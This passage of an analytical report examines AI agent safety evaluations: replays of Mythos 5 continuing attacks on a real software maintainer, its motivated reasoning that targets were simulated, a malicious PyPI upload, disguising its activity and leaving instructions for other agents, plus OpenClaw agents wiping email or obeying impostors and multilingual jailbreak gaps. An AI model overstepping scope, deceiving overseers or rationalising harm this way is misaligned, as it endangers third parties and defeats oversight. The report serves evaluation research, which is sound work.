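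The cheating study is a reason not to treat the gap as a general ranking. An Anthropic model did worse when AISI counted actions against outsiders, but OpenAI's models did worse in the cheating study, which counted milder offences such as searching the internet for the answer. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, had the lowest rate at 7.8%.

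### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's most serious run with different information to find out what drove the attack. On long tasks, an agent's history is periodically compressed into a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misdescribed real people as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, a statement that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and a warning about consequences for real people.

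From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions. A second AI system simulated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that had every clarification. The clarifications did change its answers to questions about the attack. With about four of them, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model could therefore draw the right conclusion from the information it had, but this did not affect what it did during the task.

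After 16 clarifications had stopped none of the attacks, a direct order stopped most of them. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the number was not zero, and an instruction that fails 12% of the time is not reliable. One of the clarifications had already put the maintainer out of scope, so it seems to have mattered that the researchers told the agent what not to do instead of describing the situation.

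The design limits what these rates show. The edited summary still listed steps towards the attack among the agent's plans, so the model received conflicting notes, as in the early shutdown experiments. The researchers point out that a deployer would usually state the scope in the main prompt, not in a summary. Every replay also began with an attack already under way, so the results measure willingness to continue an attack.

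That last point makes a large difference. Most of the other models also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. They included GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which almost never delivered an attack when the same researchers started them on new scenarios. Only Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the comparison, never continued. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether anyone would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

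### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file in the project meant for Anthropic's coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

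They call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. Incompetence is a poor explanation, because less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors and random mistakes would go in both directions. The errors also became more frequent as the attack went on. In 18 of 25 continuations, the results the model saw were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one did they support a link. Another Claude model, Opus 5, made these judgements, so they are not entirely independent of the kind of system being tested.

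In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic had already reached a similar diagnosis of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

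Anthropic identifies two failings. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The two can occur separately. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that it was allowed to attack. Anthropic counts this as reckless, but not as a failure to recognise reality.

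To test for bias, Anthropic showed individual results from the PyPI run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the attack. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to interpret the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic also edited the transcript and replayed it, much as AISI did. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 attack much less often. Clearer rules of engagement might therefore reduce attacks by Opus 4.7 more than clearer evidence that the environment is real would reduce attacks by Mythos 5.

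These results led Anthropic to withdraw its July explanation that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic now accepts that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs.

One of the September assessment's more reassuring findings was that Claude never tried to hide what it had done or to coordinate with other agents in the four earlier incidents. That finding does not apply to the AISI incident, which the assessment did not cover. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity after being challenged, and one agent left instructions that others later used. Anthropic's October assessment of that incident was harsher. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company called the behaviour severe and described both overreach and dishonesty.

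AISI was examining its own test, and Anthropic was examining its own model. Anthropic's findings carry some extra weight because they count against its product. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four earlier incidents. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review, which had not yet taken place when Järviniemi and colleagues reported.

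### A hundred new scenarios

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge and offered a way to attack somebody outside it. They ran each one two to five times per model and recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the reasoning of agents that did not go through with an attack.

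| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
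| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

These results provide the support that the incident counts lacked. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rank in the same order as in July, but with hundreds of runs each and no shared accounts linking the runs. The 53-point gap is far too large to be due to sampling chance, even allowing for repeated use of the same scenarios.

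GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but the last column gives different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked impractical, and Opus 5.5 mostly because the target was off limits. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's memory before the scenario had finished.

The rates are specific to these scenarios. Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21% of its July runs, but went as far as delivering an attack in 60% of the simulated runs. These all began after other approaches had failed, when an agent has the most reason to look for alternatives.

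Anthropic's own simulation shows how much the choice of scenario matters. It gave several models a misconfigured challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. The figures do not contradict each other, because Anthropic's challenge had no legitimate solution and the two teams scored different outcomes. Both tests put Mythos 5 far above the two newer Claude models, but a reader of only AISI's results would badly underestimate how often the newer models misbehave in Anthropic's simulation.

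AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's two previous models, so newer models are not always safer.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

A model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would not do to real people, in which case a simulated test would overstate the danger. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, and the test would then understate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both suspicions in the models' written reasoning.

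The size of the first problem depends on how common the suspicion is. Let *b* be the share of runs in which a model states that its tool results are fabricated, *r*₁ the attack rate in those runs and *r*₀ the attack rate in the rest. The overall rate is then

*r* = *b* × *r*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *r*₀

For Mythos 5, *r* is 60% and *b* is below 10%. Whether it attacked in all of the suspicious runs or none of them, *r*₀ would lie between about 56% and 67%, so this suspicion can account for little of its behaviour. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its results were fabricated. With *b* that high, its overall rate of 32% is compatible with any *r*₀ from 0% to 100%, so that rate is almost no evidence of what the model would do when it took the results to be genuine.

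The calculation covers only suspicions that a model writes down. It also excludes the looser suspicion that a service such as the code-sharing site GitHub is a replica inside the exercise. Models often raised this possibility, sometimes accepting it at one point in a run and rejecting it at another. All except GPT-6 Astra, however, more often stated that the services were real.

The opposite concern applies to the newest Claude models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but its successors did so much more often. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which would normally rule out a true rate above about 1%. But suppose it suspected such a test in 270 of those runs. Only the other 30 would then show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 30 runs without an attack are compatible with a rate of about 10%.

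AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to interpret the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It may come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding exercises that teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept separate from training. But a model could recognise that evaluation too, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell the two explanations apart.

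A model can also use "this is only a simulation" as an excuse. In July, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as a persona. In the replays, it defended that view with bad arguments and attacked even after the summary had contradicted it. If a model claims to be in a simulation because it is trying to finish the task, the claim does not reveal what it would do in a world it took to be real. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, but Mythos 5 said the same about the real internet.

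Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's output describes the test as a simulation. That is reasonable for Mythos 5, whose behaviour hardly changed when the information about its surroundings did. It is less clearly right for GPT-6 Astra, which recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis. Nobody yet knows whether it would stop behaving badly if it were given convincing evidence that the target was real.

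### The range of conditions

The replays and simulations support the claim that Mythos 5 is disposed to attack outsiders when it is working on a hard hacking challenge with its cyber safeguards off, its permitted routes have failed, and nobody has forbidden a particular attack. Evidence that those outsiders are real does little to stop it. AISI and Anthropic each found this using different incidents and scenarios. The comparison with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also holds in both sets of tests, so not every capable model would show this tendency to the same degree in that position.

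The evidence for a more general indifference to harm is much weaker. All of these experiments asked the model to act as an attacker, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other kinds of task. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents as severe as its four. This can't be converted into a failure rate, because in most of those runs the model would have had neither internet access nor a reason to attack anyone. But it fits the view that the behaviour needs unusual conditions.

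The safeguards that AISI switched off would also have made a difference. Anthropic studied three of its own incidents in depth and found that the cyber classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A different safeguard, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because, based on that reasoning, it also classified the environment as simulated.

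## Which other deployments a finding applies to

OpenClaw's maintainers object that *Agents of Chaos* tested their software in conditions they tell users to avoid. If they are right, the findings might apply to few agents outside the laboratory.

### The maintainers' objection

OpenClaw's maintainers repeat in their *Security trust model* that people who may be hostile to one another should not share an agent. They support a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and tell everyone else to use separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, closed about 20 vulnerability reports because they assumed hostile users on a shared system, according to *OpenClaw Is Not A Bus*, a newsletter item from a company that hosts OpenClaw agents.

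In a conference talk, Steinberger applied the same reasoning to published attacks. According to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), a summary of the talk, he advised that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner and that an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox. He criticised demonstrations that ignore this advice or deliberately expand an agent's privileges. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, an AI-generated summary of the same talk, names the study by Shapira and colleagues, which *State of the Claw* does not. It also says the researchers ran the agents in "sudo mode", with administrator rights over the machine, and left this out of the paper. The claim of omission is wrong, because the February version of the paper states that some agents had sudo permissions.

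OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website, attributes two further complaints to Steinberger and a colleague called Vignesh. One is that the researchers did not compare OpenClaw with similar systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The other is that they created the vulnerability themselves by connecting the agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The Moltbook complaint does not apply to the email case, because Ash posted there only after it had wiped its email setup. The complaint about comparisons deserves an answer regardless of who made it.

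Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. The maintainers designed OpenClaw for one operator, or for people who trust one another.
2. Their documentation excludes use by people who may be hostile to one another.
3. The researchers invited twenty people to attack the agents, and gave the agents more privileges than the maintainers recommend.
4. A failure under conditions that the maintainers exclude is not evidence against the product.
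5. The researchers tested no other system, so they cannot show that OpenClaw is less safe than the alternatives.
6. The study therefore shows little about OpenClaw.

Shapira and colleagues now accept most of the facts. They acknowledge on the study's website that their setup does not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and call it a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". The February paper's description of the setup did not say this. On the website, they also describe the unrestricted command line as a departure from OpenClaw's default settings. That may overstate the difference, because by May 2026 OpenClaw's guide described running commands without approval as the default. Letting other people give the agents orders was a clearer departure.

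The researchers tested only OpenClaw, but they don't claim that it is worse than other products, so the lack of a comparison doesn't undermine their claims. Li and colleagues later made part of that comparison. In their tests, OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw had nearly equal average safety scores, which gives no sign that OpenClaw is unusually unsafe, although the tests did not include group chats with non-owners.

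A deployer would learn more from comparing OpenClaw with and without the recommended settings. The guide's hardened baseline denies the agent its command-line and file tools, requires approval of new senders, and gives each sender a separate session. Nobody has repeated the attacks from *Agents of Chaos* against that baseline, so it is unknown how many the maintainers' advice would have stopped.

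The weakest step is the claim that a failure under excluded conditions is not evidence against the product. That depends on what the evidence is supposed to show.

### Whether the warning came first

If the maintainers wrote their warning after the study began, it would be unfair to accuse the researchers of ignoring it. The study ran from 2 to 22 February 2026, according to its website. A line-by-line history of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) dates the heading "Out of Scope" to 30 January. But it gives no date for the line beneath about hostile operators sharing a gateway, which the maintainers could have added later.

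By 21 February, the day before the study ended, OpenClaw's maintainers had warned in their security guide that their recommended settings for a shared inbox were not designed to isolate hostile users from one another. The guide's history does not show whether the warning was there when the researchers set up their agents.

The order affects how to judge the researchers' conduct, but not which deployments the findings apply to. An agent that obeyed a stranger in early February would have done so whatever the documentation said.

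In May, the maintainers' guide was written on the assumption of a single trusted operator, though they accepted an agent shared within one company team. By September, their trust model listed a mutually trusting team as a supported use and described named roles for teammates. This change makes the impersonation of Ash's owner more relevant to supported deployments, since an attacker who takes over one teammate's account can write to the agent as a trusted person.

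### Defect, risk and evidence about the model

Whether a failure is a defect in the product depends on what the maintainers promise. They usually close reports in which nobody bypassed an access control. By that standard, the email wipe was not a defect, because the non-owner had permission to message Ash and Ash had permission to change its own machine.

The "constitution" case, in which Ash followed rules that an outsider could edit, is less clear. OpenClaw's policy treats an agent's memory files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them is already a trusted operator. In the study, a non-owner changed Ash's memory just by talking to it. The maintainers could reply that everyone allowed to message an agent shares its authority, including the authority to write to its memory. That reply is consistent, but it means the files are only as trustworthy as the people the owner allows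 to message the agent.

The failures could still show a risk to users, because a product can work exactly as documented and be dangerous in the way people use it. The usual reply to the maintainers is that people do run agents this way. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, and that it connects to chat services such as Discord and Teams. Owners who want the most from it therefore have a reason to combine broad permissions with channels that other people can write in.

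The maintainers evidently expect some owners to do this. Their software includes an audit command that checks whether strangers can trigger an agent, and their guide lists open access combined with tools as the first problem to fix. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a critical blog post about an interview with Steinberger, reports that the first access control on OpenClaw's public Discord bot was a sentence in its prompt telling it to listen only to its creator. If so, OpenClaw's own team once relied on the model's obedience to protect an agent that strangers could reach.

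Steinberger's view of severity scores also supports looking at how people use the software. In his talk, he argued that a vulnerability with the maximum severity score mattered little because hardly anyone used the configuration it required. By the same reasoning, a failure in an unsupported configuration matters a great deal if many people use that configuration.

The failures are also evidence of how the models behave when non-owners make requests, whether or not OpenClaw's maintainers support that situation. Both models carried out such requests. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's incident led to good evidence about Mythos 5, although it took place in a configuration that the public cannot use. The evidence from *Agents of Chaos* is weaker because nobody repeated the cases or changed one component at a time. But the maintainers advise owners to "assume the model can be manipulated",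 so they cannot reasonably dismiss examples of manipulation as irrelevant to the model.

The objection therefore rebuts the claim that OpenClaw is defective, but it does not show that users are safe or that the models behaved well.

### Persons, settings, treatments and outcomes

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for cases that nobody studied. In their 2002 textbook on experiments, Shadish, Cook and Campbell ask whether a causal relationship persists when the persons, settings, treatments or outcomes change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies their framework to experiments on how access to AI affects people. Readers can use the same four categories to compare a red-team study with the deployments they care about.

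| | In *Agents of Chaos* | What may differ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Twenty AI researchers, encouraged to break the agents | Colleagues who mean no harm, or criminals who expect a profit |
| Settings | Two models on OpenClaw, open to non-owners, with an unrestricted command line | Another model or framework, one permitted sender, or no command line |
| Treatments | Attacks that people invented as they went, such as impersonation and guilt | Automated attacks, hidden instructions, or ordinary requests |
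| Outcomes | Any serious failure, sometimes involving made-up personal data | Financial loss, or harm to real customers |

The framework assumes that a study has established a causal relationship, which most of the cases in *Agents of Chaos* do not. In the email case, the non-owner's request was clearly part of the cause, but it is not known how much the model, the missing deletion tool and the long conversation each contributed. A reader therefore cannot be sure which of these another deployment would have to share for the finding to apply.

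*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers state the population, task, setting and AI system they expect their findings to apply to. It also advises treating a single study as informative "about a specific configuration" and not about AI in general. That advice is sound, but on its own it would make most research useless beyond the deployment studied, since no two deployments are identical. A difference between two deployments matters only if it changes the result, so readers need some reason to think it would.

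Shared software is a poor reason to expect the same result. Wang and colleagues ran 14 attacks designed to obtain passwords and keys against QClaw, a product derived from OpenClaw, and 12 succeeded. None of the 14 succeeded against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 mini. QClaw ran on a different model, so the gap has more than one possible explanation, but OpenClaw's resistance to these attacks did not carry over to QClaw.

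### Carrying over a mechanism

In *Case Study Research*, the social scientist Robert Yin distinguishes two ways to generalise. Statistical generalisation goes from a sample to the population it came from, while analytic generalisation goes from a case to a theory that researchers can test on other cases. Shapira and colleagues did not sample from the world's agents, so their cases cannot support a statistical generalisation, but they can support an analytic one if a reader can identify what each failure required and check whether another deployment has it.

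Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, gave a theory of this kind in his talk. He said that an agent is at risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. He regards this as a risk of powerful agents in general, not of OpenClaw in particular. The study's researchers largely agree, although they emphasise the limits of language models, while he draws attention to the owner's choices.

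The table applies the same method to five of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*. It shows whether a personal assistant that takes messages from only one trusted owner would meet the conditions for each failure.

| Failure | What it required | Would a single-owner assistant meet the requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Ash wiped its email setup for a non-owner | A non-owner who can message the agent, and permission to change the email setup | It may have the permission, but the gateway would block the non-owner |
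| Ash obeyed someone posing as its owner | An impostor who can message the agent, and a model that trusts display names | No, if the gateway checks account IDs |
| Attachments filled the mail server | An email address that outsiders can write to, and limited storage | Yes |
| Ash followed rules that an outsider had changed | A saved link to a document that others can edit | Yes, if the owner or the agent saves such a link |
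| Quinn's replies broke off on political subjects | A model provider whose service interrupts them | Yes |

The maintainers' objection therefore applies to only some of the failures. Restricting who can message the agent would block the first two attacks in the table but would not prevent the other three failures.

Even the email wipe may be relevant to a single owner, because its destructive step did not depend on the person being a stranger. The newsletter that published *OpenClaw Is Not A Bus* also reports that an OpenClaw agent belonging to Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, began deleting a real inbox after a mistake in a setting that should have made it ask for confirmation. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. This is one second-hand anecdote, but it suggests that an agent can take drastic action on email without a hostile user.

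Shapira and colleagues had a milder problem of this kind while setting up their agents. They told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, an instruction they were entitled to give. It repeatedly answered messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop.

A single case can support a broader conclusion if the researcher chooses it well. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg discusses critical cases, whose results have implications for many other cases. For example, Robert Michels studied oligarchy, the concentration of power in a few hands, in organisations with strong democratic ideals, where it seemed least likely. Finding it there was a reason to expect it in other organisations.

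The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were among the most likely to fail, because they had broad permissions and open channels, and twenty people were trying to cause trouble. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about agents with fewer permissions and fewer attackers. A failure in a deployment with the hardened baseline and a careful owner would support a much broader conclusion.

In a most-likely case, where an attack has the best chance of succeeding, resistance is more informative than failure. If an agent withstands an attack with no safeguard other than the model itself, there is some reason to expect the same model to withstand it in a stricter setup. But this holds only if the agent resisted for a reason that will still apply there. The agents Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email from someone claiming to be their real owner. The sender said the owner's Discord account had been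 compromised, and the agents relied on that same account to check the story. This check was circular and would have failed if the account really had been stolen.

### Carrying over a rate

Generalising a rate requires more than a shared mechanism. In *External Validity* (2014), Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim work out when researchers can transport a result, meaning that they can calculate an effect in a new population from an experiment in another. In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in how common certain characteristics are. The formula is then

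P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*), summed over all values of *z*

Here *y* is the failure, *x* is the attack and *z* is the configuration. The term do(*x*) means that someone deliberately carries out the attack, as a tester does, instead of observing where attacks happen. An asterisk marks a quantity in the new population. The formula weights each configuration's failure rate in the experiment by how common that configuration is in the new population.

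Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time against open setups, where strangers can message an agent with broad permissions, and 2% of the time against restricted ones. If 5% of deployments are open, the overall success rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.4%. If 40% are open, it is 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 2%, or 13.2%.

| Share of deployments that are open | Overall failure rate | Share of failures that occur in open deployments |
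|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 44% |
| 40% | 13.2% | 91% |

The overall rate nearly quadruples between the two rows, even though the two experimental rates stay the same. Reporting only the 30% would exaggerate the danger to a typical owner in either case. But a report that gave only the 2% would miss much of the harm, because open deployments account for nearly half of all failures even when they make up only 5% of deployments.

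The calculation is valid only under several conditions:

- The two rates must measure the same thing. A rate of attempted deletions in one setup cannot be combined with a rate of completed deletions in the other.
- Every deployment must fit one of the two categories, and the tested deployments must be typical of their category. "Open" could describe an agent with administrator rights in a public channel or one that can only look up opening hours, and these are unlikely to fail equally often.
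- Real attackers must be about as skilled and persistent as the testers. The researchers in the laboratory were probably more persistent than most people who message a company's agent.
- Owners in each category must use roughly the same mix of models and frameworks as the testers did, unless these make no difference. Since the effect of a framework can depend on the model, getting the average mix right may not be enough.
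- The rates must still be current. A new version of the model or framework can change them, and so can a new attack.
- The weights must match the unit of the rates. If 30% and 2% are rates per attack, the weights should be shares of attacks and not of deployments.

The last condition can change the answer considerably. Suppose 5% of deployments are open, but each attracts ten times as many attacks as a restricted one. Open deployments then receive 50 of every 145 attacks, or about 34%, and the overall success rate per attack is 11.7% instead of 3.4%.

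To predict that the overall failure rate would fall to 2% if every owner of an open deployment restricted it, we must also assume that the setup causes the whole 28-point gap. This assumption may be reasonable in a controlled test, where the same models face the same attacks in both setups. In real deployments, though, careful owners might also choose more resistant models. If so, restricting the careless owners' agents would not bring their failure rate down to 2%.

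*Agents of Chaos* cannot provide either rate in this calculation because it has no count of attempts and no restricted setup. The weights would remain unknown even after a perfect experiment, because they depend on what owners do.

### How owners configure their agents

The most direct evidence about configurations comes from internet scans, which try to connect to many internet addresses and identify software by how it responds. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification system for AI agents, cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 of them had material security risks, and attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 through known flaws that let them run commands remotely.

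By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and the maintainers tell owners not to expose it to the public internet. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to misconfigured Docker containers (packages for running software in isolation), cloud hosting, and owners' deliberate choices. Even if the scans overcounted tenfold, about 50,000 installations would have departed from the recommended setup. That number supports the reply to the maintainers much more strongly than the hundreds of exposed control interfaces in MITRE's report do, though the two counts may define exposure differently.

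The counts are second-hand, and their accuracy depends on how the scanners identified OpenClaw and handled duplicates. One installation can appear at several addresses, and security researchers sometimes run decoys that imitate vulnerable software. Owners may also have abandoned some instances, leaving little data for an attacker to steal.

A count of exposed instances also doesn't show what share of installations are exposed. 500,000 exposed instances would be 10% of 5 million OpenClaw installations, but 50% of 1 million. If exposed instances failed as often as the open setups in the example above, the overall failure rate would be 4.8% in the first case and 16% in the second.

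An exposed instance is not necessarily an open setup, because its gateway may still require a password or token before it accepts any instruction. An agent can also run on a home computer that no scan could reach and still take orders from everyone in a large Discord server. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on cloud machines and had a web interface protected by a token, so a scan might have counted them as exposed. But the attackers reached them mainly through Discord and email, which a scan of gateways does not test.

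*ASTELD* nevertheless describes OpenClaw's actual deployment as exposed to the internet and used by several people. The scans support only the claim about internet exposure. They cannot show how many people message an agent, whether those people trust one another, which model the agent uses, or what its tools can do. These facts determine whether most findings from *Agents of Chaos* apply.

OpenClaw's audit command could provide better data. It runs on the owner's machine and checks who can message the agent, whether rooms are open, and which tools an intruder could misuse. If a random sample of owners agreed to share the results without their personal data, researchers could estimate what share of agents combine open access with powerful tools. Volunteers would probably be more careful than other owners, so a sample of volunteers would understate that share.

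### Deployments that nobody tested

A calculation based on known configurations can still omit an important group of users. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) calls the difference between the population testers had in mind and the population that uses the system the "threat-model coverage gap". Gaikwad is responding to studies in which automated red-teaming found more vulnerabilities than human red-teamers did on standard benchmarks. Gaikwad accepts those results but points out that an automated search of a benchmark's fixed list of harms is unlikely to reveal that one is missing.

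Gaikwad supports this with examples from other fields. In 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines. Cryptographers had concentrated on whether attackers could break the mathematics, but almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and the exploitation of human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. The calibration was sound for the people they tested, but a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

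To see whether AI safety tests have a similar gap, Gaikwad took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and machine-translated them from English into five other languages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, answered them, and another model judged whether each answer was safe. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 requests about copyright because they mainly tested whether the model could write fluently in each language.

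| Language | Unsafe answers to 75 requests |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |

There were no failures in 75 English trials, which by the rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of 4% on the failure rate in English. In the other languages combined, there were 35 failures in 375 trials, a rate of 9.3%. A tester who had used only English and applied the 4% bound to all users would have been wrong, even though the calculation was correct.

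Gaikwad reports that chance would produce a gap this large between English and the other languages about 0.1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because the calculation counts five translations of the same 75 requests as 375 independent trials. But the result holds without it. Even for Tagalog alone, which had the fewest unsafe answers, chance would produce a split of five to none in that direction only about 3% of the time.

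The cause of the gap is less certain. Poor translations, errors by the judging model and weaker safety training in those languages could all have contributed, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. Gaikwad fairly describes the experiment as an existence proof. It shows that a system can pass tests in English and still fail in other languages, but it does not reliably measure the failure rate in any of them.

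The argument applies to both sides of the dispute over *Agents of Chaos*. If the maintainers tested OpenClaw only with a single trusted operator, they could get an accurate result but learn nothing about owners who let strangers in. Anderson's cash machines are a close parallel, because those losses also came from how people deployed the system. The laboratory's coverage was narrow too, since all twenty participants were AI researchers, who may think of different attacks from those a fraudster or an angry former employee would try.

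Gaikwad accepts that developers can narrow the gap by fixing problems as users report them, and notes that an earlier study of GPT-4 in 2023 found a much higher failure rate of 79% for attacks in other languages. But developers can fix only the failures they hear about. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harms to people whom those outlets rarely cover. Gaikwad therefore recommends involving evaluators from outside the developers' own communities. Gaikwad also names results that would count against the argument, such as automated attackers working from an English-centred list finding harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators do.

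In the weighted calculation, an untested group has a weight but no measured failure rate. Suppose 10% of deployments belong to a type that nobody has tested, and the other 90% have an average failure rate of 3.4%. The tested deployments contribute 3.1 percentage points to the overall rate, and the untested ones could add anything from 0 to 10. The overall rate is therefore between 3.1% and 13.1%, and further tests of the 90% would hardly narrow that range.

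## What a red-team report should say about the configuration

Readers can apply a red-team finding to another deployment only if they know what the original deployment was like and what the testers did to it. The detail they need depends on what they want to infer. Someone who wants a failure rate needs a count of attempts, and someone who runs a different agent needs to know who could message the agent that failed.

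### The reporting list

Each item below helps to answer a question that readers could otherwise only guess at.

| What to report | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which model does the failure count against? |
| Framework version, and changes during the study | Does the same code still run elsewhere? |
| Written instructions | Did the agent break a rule, or did it never have one? |
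| Tools and permissions | Could a restriction have prevented the harm? |
| Memory | Did earlier conversations contribute? |
| Who could message the agent | Which other agents could someone attack in this way? |
| Safeguards on or off | Does the result describe a product that people can use? |
| Departures from defaults and from documented advice | Are other owners likely to have the same setup? |
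| Human interventions | How much did the agent do without help? |
| Attackers' skill, access and time | Who else could carry out the attack? |
| All attempts, including failures | How often did the attack work? |
| Scoring rule | What counted as a failure, and who decided? |
| Repetitions | Was the result a matter of chance? |

A model's name alone does not fully describe the configuration tested. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks for agents, tested models with different reasoning budgets. On workflow tasks, a higher budget raised the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all three tries by 23.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 points.

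The framework's version matters because bugs in the framework can look like the model's behaviour. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents rarely acted without a prompt from a person, and OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run. One agent, Ash, had no working scheduler for the first few days. Shapira and colleagues say that these faults may partly explain the agents' passivity, but the agents showed the same passivity after an upgrade and repairs. Readers can rule out the faults as the whole explanation only because the researchers reported the faults and the date of the upgrade.

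Instructions can change a result just as much. An explicit prohibition, for example, stopped most of the replayed Mythos 5 attacks. If an agent can edit its own instructions and memory, the report should include both as they were originally and as they were just before the failure.

A red-team report needs to list the software's defaults and its documented advice separately, because an owner can follow one and not the other. For example, an owner who kept OpenClaw's May 2026 defaults would not have been following its hardened baseline, which denies the agent a command line.

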